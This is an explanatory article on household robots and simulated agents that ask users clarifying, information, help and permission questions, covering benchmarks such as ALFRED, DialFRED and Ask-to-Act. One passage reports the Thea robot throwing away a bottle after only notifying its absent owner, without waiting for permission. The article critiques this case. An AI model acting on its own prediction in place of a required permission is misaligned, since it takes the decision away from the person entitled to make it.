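# Embodied agents that ask their users questions: benchmarks, trust, oversight and responsibility

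## Embodied agents and the kinds of question they ask

An embodied agent is a robot, physical or simulated, that perceives its surroundings and acts in them. Examples include a wheeled machine that fetches drinks from a pantry and a program that steers a virtual camera and gripper through a computer model of a kitchen. People usually tell such an agent what to do in ordinary language. Researchers call turning these requests into actions "instruction following."

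Requests in ordinary language can leave out details an agent needs. Someone who wants "the cup" may own six, and someone who wants a charger may have forgotten which drawer it is in. The agent can then guess, search, give up or ask. In most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, the agent gets a command, acts and receives a score, with no chance to ask. A smaller group of benchmarks also lets the agent ask the user questions and use the answers. Asking can rescue a task that would otherwise fail. It also draws users back into work they had handed over, which bears on how far they trust the agent, how much control they keep and who is responsible for the result.

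### Simulators, skills and a partial view

Most testing happens in household simulators. A simulator draws a room from the agent's viewpoint, records the location and state of every object, and updates the record whenever the agent acts. The agent has no access to this record. It gets camera images, which don't show the inside of a closed drawer or the room next door. This is called partial observability. Physical robots have the same limit. An embodied agent sees "only a local, momentary slice of the world", as Wang, Wang and colleagues put it in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), and has to piece the rest together from memory.

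In many current designs, a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, chooses what the agent does next. The model usually picks a skill from a list rather than commanding the motors, and separate software carries the skill out. *Vanguard* (2026), a paper on agents in which one model drafts actions and a second steps in when needed, includes a household test of this type called EB-ALFRED. The model reads an instruction, looks at a first-person image and chooses among eight skills (navigate to, pick up, put down, open, close, turn on, turn off and slice), none of which lets it ask the user a question.

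Whoever writes an agent's list of skills helps decide what the agent cannot do. In July 2026 Berman, Ilie and colleagues reported in *Claude plays robotics* that general-purpose models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves and did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller. When the models had to direct each movement of a simulated arm's gripper, the best of them completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. Three months later, in *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92% of 100 simulated tasks when it controlled the arm's movements directly, 61% when it had only packaged skills, and 85% when it could use both. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their figures does not measure progress. But the 92% and 61% results came from the same model on the same tasks, which means that an agent may be unable to do something because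 of its skill list rather than its model.

### ALFRED, a test without questions

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark in which the agent may ask questions, describes the usual arrangement as "one-way communication", where the human commands and the agent follows. It builds on *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a clear example of that arrangement. *ALFRED* uses 120 simulated rooms, thirty each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A planning program with full knowledge of every room produced 8,055 demonstrations of chores such as rinsing a mug or heating a slice of potato, averaging about 50 steps. Paid online workers watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote 25,743 sets of directions for a "smart robot", each stating the goal in one sentence and listing the steps for reaching it.

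At test time the agent receives the directions, sees the room through its camera and picks one of 13 actions at every step. Five of the actions move the agent or tilt its view, seven handle objects, and one ends the attempt. To handle an object, the agent must also mark the object's pixels in the image. None of the actions lets the agent send a message. The attempt ends early if the agent takes more than 1,000 steps or makes more than ten failed moves, such as walking into a wall.

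A scoring program then compares the final state of the room with the goal. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the attempt succeeds if any potato slice is hot and on any counter. The success rate is the share of tasks whose goal the agent fully achieves. A second score gives partial credit. An agent that slices the potato but leaves a cold slice on the counter gets credit for two of four conditions.

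Under this rule the agent never needs to know which potato the person had in mind, because any potato counts. Shridhar and colleagues also discarded directions that most of their checkers picked out as different from the others for the same demonstration. An able agent can therefore complete the remaining tasks without asking anything. Five people, limited to the same 13 actions and unable to ask questions, completed 91% of 100 tasks in rooms that were not in the training data. The best of the first models completed 4% in familiar rooms and 0.5% in new ones. These early models failed at seeing, planning and handling things, and the ban on questions cannot explain the gap because it applied to the people too.

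Later systems closed much of the gap. *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) reached 65.09% in familiar rooms and 60.79% in new ones, and lost only about four or five points when its agent received the goal without the list of steps. The agent builds a map of the room as it goes. Until its camera finds the object it needs, however, it walks to randomly chosen spots on that map, although someone who lived there could have told it where to look.

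A high success rate is also weaker evidence of what an agent knows than it appears to be. ALFWorld is a household benchmark that agents play as a text game, with written descriptions in place of images. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tests a script that visits cupboards and tables in a fixed order and checks only whether the target is there. The script solved every game in the set of unseen homes. When all the descriptions were blanked out, the strongest of six openly available language models still solved 75% of the same games. These results come from text games and may not carry over to agents that work from a camera. Still, if an agent can succeed without using what it observes, its success doesn't show that it can tell what information it is missing, which it must be able to do before it can ask good questions.

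### Four things an agent can lack

A query is any message that the agent initiates and expects an answer to. The useful way to sort queries is by what the agent lacks when it sends them, because that determines who or what could supply it.

If the agent does not know what the user wants, it asks a clarifying question, such as "Do you want the bread knife or the paring knife?" If it does not know a fact about its surroundings, such as where an object is, it asks an information question. If it is unable to do something, it makes a help request, such as asking a person to open a jar too wide for its gripper. It makes a permission request to ask whether it may take a particular action, even if it knows what the user wants and is able to do it. A notification tells the user something rather than asking a question, and the agent carries on without waiting for an answer.

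Work on what robots fail to understand supports parts of this division. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people first-person videos of homes and collected 500 questions the viewers would ask a robot there. For 32.4% of the questions, the robot would lack information it needed to answer. The researchers traced some of these gaps to the robot's limits in sensing and acting, such as being unable to see into a closed box or read a bedroom's floor area off an image. Other gaps came from the person's words, as when somebody asks what is on the white cabinet in a room with several, or whether a painting is beautiful.

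In the same study, Wu and colleagues tested six vision-language models on questions the models should have declined to answer, and found that they handled the two kinds of gap very differently. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, declined 86.3% of the questions that depended on unavailable information but only 4.4% of those whose wording fitted several objects. No model exceeded 11% on the second group, while people reached 88.55%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The difference between the two groups is a more durable finding than the scores themselves, since a single score for "knowing when to ask" would have hidden it.

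*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction for commands. Its method classifies a command as clear, ambiguous or infeasible, and generates a question for the user only when the command is ambiguous. This separates not knowing what the user wants from not being able to do it. Neither scheme covers whether the user has the authority to request an action. The robot Wu and colleagues had in mind only answers questions, so it has nothing to seek permission for, and *CLARA*'s categories concern whether the robot understands a command and can carry it out. But a user may have no right to order a robot to empty a housemate's desk drawer, even if the command is clear and easy to carry out.

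### Hard cases

A rough way to classify an agent's question is to ask whether a complete and accurate view of the home would answer it. If so, it is an information question. If not, and the question concerns what the user wants, it is a clarifying question. "Where is the knife?" is an information question, because a robot with enough time and access to every drawer could find the knife by looking. Asking saves a search, and whether that justifies interrupting the user depends on how long the search would take and how busy the user is. "Which knife?" is a clarifying question if two knives lie on the table and the user has one of them in mind, because the robot cannot tell by looking which one the user means.

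The test has to apply to the situation rather than the sentence. When a user asks Wang and colleagues' robot system for "the red cup" and its map lists three cups without their colours, the model can check the colours in stored pictures of the cups. The agent can fill this gap in its information without asking "Which cup?" If all three cups turn out to be red, only the user can say which one they want.

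Conversely, a question that seems to be about a place can be about what someone wants. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Task Matters*, put 28 people into pairs and gave each pair a refrigerator to organise and a cocktail to mix. One partner knew how the job should go. The other did the work, had to follow the first partner's habits and preferences, and could learn them only by asking. Hu and colleagues coded one question from the refrigerator task, "Should I put the milk on the top shelf?", as a question about spatial layout, separately from questions about the partner's preferences. That is right by topic, but an agent that asked it would be asking a clarifying question, because even a perfect view of the refrigerator would not reveal where its owner wants the milk. "How much juice should I pour?", which the researchers coded under quantities, is also a clarifying question if the answer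 depends on the drinker's taste, but it is a factual question if there is a recipe on the wall.

"Shall I throw this away?" can be a clarifying question or a permission request, depending on why the robot asks. If a robot finds a half-full bottle and cannot tell whether the user regards it as rubbish, it is asking what the user wants. If the bottle is plainly empty and the user has asked for a tidy desk, but a house rule requires the robot to check before it discards anything, it is asking for authority to act. A "yes" lets the robot discard the bottle in either case, but a "no" has different consequences. From a "no" to the clarifying question, the robot learns something about what this person keeps and might apply it to the next half-full bottle, whereas from a "no" to the permission request it learns only that it must leave this bottle alone.

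The difference between asking for clarification and asking for permission matters even more when the agent is confident. An agent that has watched someone bin a hundred empty bottles can reasonably skip the clarifying question because it already has the information the answer would provide, but this does not give it permission to act. If the rule requiring permission exists to reserve the decision for a person, the agent breaks it by acting on even a very good prediction that the owner would say yes. Permission requests can therefore serve as a safeguard, provided that the person gives them real attention.

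Some messages address two gaps in knowledge at once. Wu and colleagues give the example of a person who asks what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is none. The person may be mistaken about the room, or may mean a different toy or a different bed. A sensible reply says that there is no teddy bear on the bed and asks what the person meant. A benchmark that assigns each message to only one category will misclassify this reply.

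### From collaborative control to Thea

Robots asked people questions long before language models existed. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) described a system they built for driving a robot remotely, based on a principle they named collaborative control. In ordinary remote driving, the robot follows commands and has no way to get advice when it is stuck. Under collaborative control, it could consult its operator as another source of information when its own perception or judgement was not enough.

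Fong and colleagues had eight volunteers each spend about an hour steering a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer. A light on the screen blinked when the robot had a question, and the driver had to stop steering to open it and reply. The experimenters provoked some of the questions by feeding the robot false temperature readings or secretly stalling its motors with a remote emergency stop. The questions could fit more than one of the four kinds. "Can I drive through?", which came with a camera image, is worded as a request for permission, but the robot needed somebody to judge whether the gap was passable. When the robot stopped because of heat and asked where to set the temperature limit, it was asking the driver to decide how much risk was acceptable.

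When the robot asked about its temperature limit, one driver raised the limit slightly and expected the robot to ask again, while another set it very high "so I won't be bothered again". A third driver, in a narrow passage, got questions about temperature, the gap ahead and the robot's top speed in quick succession. He complained that they were annoying and ignored the robot until it would not move without an answer. Repeated questions about battery power reminded another participant of junk e-mail. Some questions expired before anyone noticed the light.

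Fong and colleagues concluded that the questions helped novices understand what problem the robot was having, that experts grew tired of them, and that "human assistance is a limited resource". The study used observation and interviews with eight people and had no comparison group that drove without questions. It shows that people may ignore a robot's questions, or answer them just to make them stop, but it cannot show how often that happens or whether the questions improved the driving.

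Thea, the system that Wang and colleagues described in July 2026, uses much stronger software. A vision-language model reads the latest camera images and a summary of where objects are, then calls one tool, sees the result and chooses again. The tools include moving the base, grasping an object, opening a drawer and two ways of contacting the user. The first, query_user, sends a question and waits for the answer. The designers intend it for choosing among lookalike objects, confirming a borderline action and getting permission before the robot touches something personal, so it carries both clarifying questions and permission requests. The second, notify_user, sends a message and lets the robot carry on. Its intended uses include telling the user that a task is beyond the robot. The robot can therefore report that it is unable to do something without requesting help. The report becomes a help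 request only if the robot also asks for something and waits for it.

Two features of Thea address complaints from Fong and colleagues' drivers. One driver found "Can I drive through?" too vague about where the robot planned to go; Thea's questions can include camera views and a list of the objects involved. Drivers also complained that the older robot repeated itself; Thea stores settled answers as standing preferences so that it need not ask again. In Fong and colleagues' 2003 system, safety routines could halt the robot until the driver replied, whereas in Thea the model decides whether to ask. Wang and colleagues made some checks mandatory, including measuring the distance to nearby obstacles before the robot's base moves, but the model is not required to ask the user's permission.

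Three logs of the robot at work show the model making that decision. In one, a user asks for a bottle of water. The robot reaches the pantry, sees no bottle that is clearly water, and asks, "No plain water; which drink should I bring?" With this question it both corrects a false assumption and asks for a preference. The user picks orange juice and the robot delivers it. In another log, the user wants a power bank that appears nowhere on the robot's map. Rather than ask where it is, the robot drives to a cabinet, opens the upper drawer, finds nothing, closes it and finds the power bank in the lower one. This follows the designers' policy of asking only as a last resort, although the user may have known which drawer it was in. Wang and colleagues chose these logs as demonstrations. They measured task success and the accuracy of the component that judges whether an action worked, but not how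 often the model asks when it should.

The remaining log starts without a user request. The robot waits until nobody is at a desk and objects remain on it, then loads a written set of tidying rules. It classes an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish and leaves a laptop and a charging power bank alone. It tells the absent owner about the bottle: "I will discard it and leave the other items untouched." Then it drops the bottle in the bin. The robot relied on the tidying rules both for what the owner wanted and for permission to act, instead of asking "Shall I throw this away?" Its message was a notification, so it did not wait for an objection. Had the model called query_user instead, the bottle would have stayed on the desk until the owner replied.

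## DialFRED, a benchmark in which the agent may ask

Logs like Thea's cannot show whether asking helps, because nobody ran the same errands without the questions. Measuring the benefit requires a large set of tasks, an agent that can ask questions, something to answer them, and scores for the same tasks with no questions allowed. DialFRED, which Gao and colleagues published in 2022 with support from Amazon's Alexa AI group, was an early attempt to provide all of this for household chores. In DialFRED the agent must decide whether to start a dialogue, whereas TEACh, a slightly older benchmark built from recorded conversations about chores, tests whether an agent can act on one.

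In the paper's opening example, a person tells the robot to move to the kitchen table and pick up the knife. The robot asks where the table is and learns that it is to the left. The robot finds two knives on the table, so it asks what the knife looks like, learns that it is yellow, and picks it up.

### Twenty-five tasks from eight

ALFRED's chores are too regular for an agent to need to ask questions. They are made up of eight kinds of step, such as going somewhere, slicing something or heating it, and the actions within each kind hardly vary. To cool an object, the robot always opens the fridge, puts the object in, closes the door, opens it again and takes the object out. Some earlier systems did well without reading the detailed directions. They used the goal sentence to work out which of seven types of chore they had to do.

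Gao and colleagues therefore split some of these steps and merged others. Cleaning an object became three separate tasks: putting it in the sink, turning the tap on and turning it off. "Go to the fridge" and "open the fridge" became a single task. This produced 25 task types, each scored separately. Heating an apple takes eight actions, while closing a drawer the robot already faces takes one, and in 12 of the 25 types the robot does not have to go anywhere. DialFRED success rates should not be compared with ALFRED ones, because ALFRED tasks are whole chores and DialFRED tasks are only parts of them.

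They also shortened the instructions. "Open the microwave" can now include crossing the room first. Whether the robot has to walk depends on where it is standing, so it can no longer tell from the words alone what to do. The benchmark has 34,253 training tasks, 1,296 validation tasks in the same rooms (the "seen" split) and 1,363 in rooms absent from the training data (the "unseen" split).

### What 53,000 questions were worth asking

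To learn what people would ask, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker watched a ten-second clip of the room just before a task began, read the instruction and chose a question that might help. A program generated most of the options by fitting nouns from the instruction into templates. The questions were about location ("Where is the egg?"), appearance ("What does the egg look like?") or direction ("Which direction should I turn to?"). Workers could also type their own. They then watched a demonstration of the task, used it to answer their question, and said whether the question had been necessary. Two workers did this for each of 29,376 tasks, and the published data contain about 53,000 questions with answers.

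The two workers agreed on the question only slightly more often than chance would predict. Gao and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, a statistic that corrects the rate of agreement for luck:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of cases in which people agreed, and Pₑ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance if they had picked each option at random with its overall frequency. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For illustration, suppose that only the type of question counted. In the human data, 72% of questions were about location, 22% about appearance and 6% about direction. Two people picking at random from that mix would agree 57% of the time, so a kappa of 0.13 would mean that people actually agreed about 63% of the time.

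Careful workers can still disagree about which question to ask. "Where is the fork?" and "Which direction should I turn to?" can lead a robot to the same counter, and in an easy task no question helps much, so the choice is arbitrary. Low agreement means that there is usually no single correct question to mark an agent against. A model that only imitates these workers learns from choices that a second worker would often not have made. It makes more sense to judge a question by whether the task then succeeds, which is how DialFRED scores its agents.

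During the tests, the answers come from an oracle, a program with access to the simulator's hidden data. For a location question, it finds the object's position relative to the robot and what the object is in or on, then fills in a template to produce an answer such as "The fork is behind you on the countertop." A worker had written, "It is on the kitchen island behind you." For appearance, the oracle converts the object's pixels to a colour name and looks up its material. For direction, it compares the robot's starting point with where the demonstration ended. A direction answer therefore reveals part of the solution, and a real user would have to work out where the robot needed to go to give it.

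### The questioner and the performer

Gao and colleagues split their agent into two neural networks. The questioner decides whether to ask and what to ask, and the performer chooses physical actions. A task runs as follows:

1. The questioner reads the instruction and the current camera image. It produces either a pair of symbols, such as "location" and "fork", or a symbol meaning that it has no question.
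2. If there is a question, the oracle answers it, and the question and answer join the instruction as text.
3. The performer takes in this text, the images so far and its own earlier actions, and predicts the next action. It does this for five steps.
4. The questioner gets another chance to ask, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

The researchers first trained the performer to imitate demonstrations that came with many combinations of questions and answers. They then trained the questioner to imitate the workers' choices, and improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. They kept the performer fixed during this last stage, so the questioner learned which answers helped this particular performer. Another robot or a person may need different answers.

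### The price of a question

The agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task. It loses 0.01 for every step, 0.05 for every question and 0.1 for every invalid question. A question is invalid if the oracle cannot answer it, for example because it concerns the appearance of an object unrelated to the task.

These numbers imply an exchange rate. If a question raises the chance of success by Δp and saves Δn steps on average, it pays for itself when

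Δp + 0.01 × Δn > 0.05.

To be worth asking, a question has to save more than five steps if it doesn't change the chance of success, or raise that chance by more than five percentage points if it saves no steps. Smaller benefits can also be enough together. For example, gaining three percentage points and saving three steps is worth 0.06 in total, which just justifies asking. The benefit has to be larger still when the question might be invalid.

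The penalty for steps can also outweigh everything else in the reward. An attempt may run to 1,000 steps, which would bring a penalty of 10, or ten times the reward for succeeding. A question that saves the robot 100 steps of wandering raises the total reward as much as completing the task does, even if the robot then fails.

This scheme does not measure how much an interruption burdens a person. The researchers chose the five-step penalty, and it is the same for the tenth question as for the first. The drivers in Fong and colleagues' 2003 study grew more irritated as they were asked more questions, so a penalty based on their reactions would have risen with each question.

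### When the performer hesitates

The researchers also tried a simpler way to decide when to ask, which they call "model confusion". At each step the performer gives every possible action a probability. The rule compares the two most likely actions and treats the performer as confused if the gap between them is ever too small:

minₜ (p₁,ₜ − p₂,ₜ) < ε

Here p₁,ₜ and p₂,ₜ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at step t, and ε is a threshold, which they set at 0.5. If the performer gives "move forward" 0.6 and "turn left" 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the rule calls for a question. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the gap is 0.85 and the rule does not. With this threshold, a top probability below 0.5 always triggers the rule and one of 0.75 or more never does. The rule uses the smallest gap in the whole sequence, so a single step with a gap below 0.5 is enough to call for a question.

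The rule detects only uncertainty about which action to take, so it misses cases where the performer walks confidently towards the wrong knife. It also doesn't determine what to ask, so something else has to choose the question.

### Results in familiar and new rooms

The table gives the share of tasks completed under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Questions per task | Success, seen rooms | Success, unseen rooms |
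|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 25.4% | 18.3% |
| Random questions | 0.81 | 39.9% | 27.9% |
| Random question when the performer is confused | 0.52 | 46.6% | 29.5% |
| All answers supplied at the start | 3.24 | 43.4% | 32.0% |
| Trained questioner, at the start only | 0.37 | 47.3% | 32.7% |
| Trained questioner, every ten steps | 0.36 | 46.3% | 32.4% |
| Trained questioner, when the performer is confused | 0.31 | 47.1% | 33.0% |
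| Trained questioner, every five steps | 0.71 | 47.8% | 33.6% |
| Trained questioner, every step, with cheaper questions | 21.39 | 51.9% | 34.7% |

Only the last column is a fair test of the questioner, because the questioner was trained with reinforcement learning on the tasks in the seen split.

In unseen rooms, the agent's success rate was 18.3% when it could not ask questions and 33.6% with the trained questioner. Asking at random raised the rate to 27.9%, about 63% of that gain. The random method chose with equal probability among the three question types and no question, then supplied answers about every relevant object. Most of the benefit therefore came from having some additional true information about the task, and learning what to ask added 5.7 points.

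Even the gain from random questions is hard to interpret, because the agent that could not ask used a performer trained on instructions alone, while the agents that could ask shared a performer trained with answers attached. Some of the gain may come from that difference in training. Running the second performer without questions would give a cleaner comparison. The comparison between random and learned questions does not have this problem, since both use the same performer.

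Smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. The trained questioner beat the agent that had all the answers by 1.6 points, or about 22 tasks out of 1,363. Chance in the choice of tasks alone gives each success rate a standard error of about 1.3 points, and training adds more noise. In *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) saw success rates vary by about 3% when they trained the same type of model on ALFRED from different random starting points. Learned questions beat random ones by more than that, but their lead over supplying every answer is smaller. It is still notable that 0.71 questions did as well as 3.24.

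Even with every answer, the agent still failed 68% of the time, which also limits what better questions could achieve here. Unless the performer needed facts that the three question types do not cover, most of its failures came from mistakes in seeing, planning and handling objects.

A second score, the path-weighted success rate, gives less credit for a success if the agent took more steps than the demonstration, so taking 20 steps instead of 10 earns half credit. This score rose from 11.4% without questions to 20.4% with the trained questioner, almost exactly in proportion to plain success. The agent completed more tasks, but there is no sign that it took shorter routes. This is only a rough indication, because the agent was probably also completing some harder tasks.

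The trade-off is clearest when the penalty for asking is small. To encourage questions, the researchers cut the penalty to 0.002 per question and 0.01 per invalid question, and let the questioner ask after every step. It asked 21.39 questions per task and completed 34.7% of tasks in unseen rooms. Compared with the usual setup, it asked about 28,000 more questions and completed 15 more tasks. Under the usual penalty, 21.39 questions would subtract 1.07 from the reward, more than the agent earns for finishing the task.

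The additional questions helped more in familiar rooms, where success rose by 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 in unfamiliar ones. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that ask for directions as they move through a building. Asking more often kept raising success in places the agent knew, but the benefit levelled off in new ones. The contrast in DialFRED is less informative because the questioner had been trained on the familiar tasks.

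The method with the highest success rate does not clearly score best under the benchmark's own rewards and penalties. Asking every five steps completed 0.6 percentage points more tasks than asking only when the performer was confused, which adds 0.006 to the average score per task. But it also used 0.40 more questions per task, which subtracts 0.02, so it would have to save about one and a half steps per task to make up the difference. A good rule for when to ask can apparently eliminate more than half of the questions with little loss, provided that a trained questioner still chooses what to ask. When the questions were chosen at random, the confusion rule did well in familiar rooms, but its success rate was only 29.5% in new ones.

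### Withholding half the answers

In another test, Gao and colleagues made the oracle withhold half of its answers to one type of question at a time. The trained questioner's success rate in unseen rooms fell from 33.6% to 32.2% when the oracle withheld location answers, to 32.4% for appearance and to 33.0% for direction. The agent that asked random questions lost more, between 2.2 and 2.4 percentage points.

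The researchers attribute the difference to the trained questioner's ability to change what it asks. When location answers became unreliable, location questions fell from 65% to 47% of its total, and direction questions rose from 21% to 38%. This substitution makes sense, since either answer can guide a robot to an object. The other shifts are harder to explain. When appearance answers went missing, the questioner also nearly stopped asking about direction, although the oracle still answered those questions in full. It asked only 0.40 questions per task, and 92% of them were about location.

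Gao and colleagues conclude that location answers are probably the most useful, because removing them lowered the score most. The evidence for this ranking is thin. Removing location answers lowered the score by only 0.2 points more than removing appearance answers, a difference of about three tasks, and the random questioner's score fell by almost the same amount whichever type was missing. The random questioner's baseline score also varies by more than 0.2 points, from 28.4% in this test to 27.9% in the main results.

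The test suggests that the performer uses the answers it receives. This was in doubt because Akula, Gella and colleagues found in *ALFRED-L* that models trained on ALFRED do not respond enough to changes in their instructions. A stronger check would be to give false answers and see whether the robot goes to the wrong place. Chen and Chen did something similar in the text game ALFWorld, where the success rate of the strongest openly available model they tested fell by 27 points when it was told a false location. In the DialFRED experiments, the oracle sometimes withheld an answer but never gave a wrong one, so a high score cannot show whether an agent would notice a user's mistake.

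### Later systems

*DialMAT* (Kaneda, Korekata and colleagues, 2023), which won a 2023 competition on DialFRED, kept the original design for the questioner but rebuilt the performer, which carries out the tasks. The new performer used stronger text and image features from pretrained networks. During training, its internal representations of words, images and actions were also disturbed in the ways most likely to cause errors, so that it would learn to choose correctly despite small changes. On 678 of the unseen validation tasks, the system completed 39%, compared with 34% without the disturbances and 31% for the original system.

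On the competition's hidden test set, however, the same system completed only 14%. Kaneda and colleagues give no hidden-test score for the original system, so the hidden tasks may be much harder, or the new design may have suited the validation rooms in particular. The second possibility has a precedent in an ALFRED model by Kim and colleagues, which beat a rival on unseen validation rooms, 13.8% to 12.55%, but lost to it on unseen test rooms, 8.57% to 15.43%. They suspect that researchers can unintentionally fit their design choices to one set of new rooms. The original DialFRED figures also come from validation rooms, so the 33.6% may be too high for the same reason.

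A language model can also do the planning without DialFRED's thousands of demonstrations. *HELPER-X* (Sarch, Somani and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a few worked examples and had it write each plan as a short program. The available commands included asking the oracle about location, appearance and direction. The agent asked when it did not know where a required object was, or when it had seen several objects of the same kind. With these triggers, the agent knows which information is missing, whereas the confusion rule uses the performer's hesitation as a sign that something is missing.

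One version of the agent completed 18.96% of tasks in unseen rooms with questions and 16.48% without. Another version, which drew its examples from a memory shared across several benchmarks, reached 19.99%. These scores are barely higher than that of the original agent that could not ask, but the comparison is unequal because that agent had trained on thousands of demonstrations. The system also used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, which is far weaker than current models. The 2.5-point gain from questions is more useful because it compares the same system with and without them. It is much smaller than the 15.3-point gain in the original study, which may have overstated the benefit by comparing two different performers. Sarch and colleagues' agent may also have needed answers less, since it kept a map and could guess where to search, or it may have failed too often at carrying out its plans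 for the answers to matter.

### Locations rather than wishes

Most questions in DialFRED are information questions. About 65% of the trained questioner's questions were about where something was, and 21% were about which way to turn. The answers save the robot some searching, but would save less if it had a better map or moved faster.

Appearance questions come closer to clarifying what someone wants. Sarch and colleagues point out that DialFRED requires the robot to handle a specific object, such as a particular potato, while ALFRED accepts any potato. If there are two knives on the table, the robot can use the answer "yellow" to pick up the right one. Appearance questions made up 14% of those the trained questioner asked, and some may only have helped the robot recognise an object when there was no other of its kind.

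The yellow knife is the right one because the planning program that produced the ALFRED demonstration happened to use it, not because anyone wanted it. The workers who answered questions about such objects were describing a video. The oracle can report an object's colour, but it has no template for saying which of two drinks somebody would prefer or whether the robot may open a housemate's drawer.

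## Benchmarks in which the agent must find out which object is meant

DialFRED's robot mostly asks for facts. A robot told to fetch "the cup" from a kitchen with five cups has to either ask which one the person means or guess.

Several research groups have built benchmarks in which the instruction fits several objects but only one is the target. They give the target's identity only to an oracle, which acts as the user. The oracle always knows the answer, which makes it an easier user than a person. But the robot faces the same problem it would face with a real user, because nothing in the room reveals which object is meant.

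### Ask-to-Act and its five ambiguities

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, introduced a task called Ask-to-Act. A simulated robot in an unfamiliar home receives an instruction such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table". It has to search for the cups, work out which one the user means, and deliver it. The objects can differ in five ways:

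- **Attribute:** the objects differ in colour or type, such as a blue, a white and an orange shoe.
- **Location:** the objects look alike but lie in different places, such as red cups on a table and on the kitchen counter.
- **Size:** one red bowl is large and the other is small.
- **Attribute and location:** the agent has to combine colour and place to single out the target with as few questions as possible.
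- **Size with attribute or location:** for example, there is a large blue shoe on a cabinet and a small one on the sofa.

The agent may ask only whether the target is a particular object ("Is it the red cup?"), in a particular place, or a particular size. The oracle, a language model, answers yes or no. These limits let the researchers work out the answers and rewards before training, which saved a lot of computing. They also rule out the reply a person would most naturally give, "the green one". An agent needs at least two questions to be sure of picking the right cup out of four, because each yes or no can at best halve the number of candidates.

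For everything else, the agent chooses from 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up a named object or going to a named piece of furniture. The test therefore measures the agent's decisions rather than how well it grasps things.

### Paying the agent for useful questions

DialFRED's reward scheme charged the agent for every question. Ramrakhya and colleagues instead pay it for questions that help. Before training, they give Llama 3, a language model, a written description of the room, the instruction and the identity of the target. The model lists the subgoals of the task, such as finding the cups and picking up the right one, and every sequence of questions that would identify the target. These lists determine the agent's reward at each step:

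reward = 10 × S + 2.5 × G + U / K − 0.05 × E − 0.01

S is 1 when the agent completes the task, G when it completes a subgoal, U when it asks a useful question, and E when it asks a question beyond its budget. Each is otherwise 0. K is the smallest number of questions needed to identify the object the user wants, and the budget is normally K. If K is 2, the agent earns 0.5 for each of the two useful questions and nothing for further questions.

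Whether a question is useful depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose four cups of different colours are on one table and the user has ruled out the red one. Asking "Is it the blue cup?" would narrow the choice, but asking "Is it on the table?" would not, because all the cups are on it.

The penalty for each additional question is 0.05, which is one two-hundredth of the reward for success, compared with one-twentieth in DialFRED. If the other terms stay the same, an extra question only has to raise the chance of success by half a percentage point to offset its penalty. It is therefore unsurprising that the trained agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as it needed.

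### What the agent learned

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small vision-language model with this reward and tested it in homes not used in training. The "unseen scenes" tests had the same kinds of ambiguity as the training tasks. The "unseen tasks" tests required more questions than the training tasks, for instance because there were three or four candidates instead of two.

| Agent | Success, unseen scenes | Success, unseen tasks | Questions asked as a multiple of the minimum (scenes / tasks) |
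|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of object, perfect planning | 37.3% | 23.7% | none |
| Trained with the full reward but unable to ask | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 / 0 |
| Rewarded only for success | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Rewarded for subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Trained to imitate demonstrations | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Trained with the full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

The agent that could not ask questions did about as well as random choice, as expected if the room contains no clue to what the user wants. Unlike in DialFRED, the agents with and without questions had the same kind of training. Questions added 56 percentage points in unseen scenes and 43 on unseen tasks. But the researchers made every request ambiguous, so these figures measure how well an agent uses questions when it needs them, not how often a household robot would need them.

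The rewards mattered as much as the ability to ask. An agent rewarded only for completing the whole task learned nothing, probably because it almost never did so by chance. An agent rewarded for subgoals asked nearly four times the minimum number of questions but still did no better than guessing. It had not learned to ask useful questions or to use the answers.

Ramrakhya and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without training it on the task. With a few worked examples and a complete written list of objects and their locations, it succeeded in 96.2% of unseen scenes. When it had to explore to fill in the list, its success rate fell to 61.8%, and a version that worked from camera images reached 25.2%. The model could evidently compose good questions once it knew the candidates, but it had difficulty finding and recognising them.

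### A score for efficient asking

The success rate takes no account of how many questions the agent asks, so Ramrakhya and colleagues added an efficiency score:

score = success / (1 + |relevant questions − K| + irrelevant questions)

Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent gets full marks only if it succeeds after asking exactly the minimum number of questions, K, all of them relevant. If K is 2, an agent that asks nothing and happens to pick the right cup scores 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. That is higher than the 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25 for an agent that asks the two relevant questions and three needless ones, then brings the right cup.

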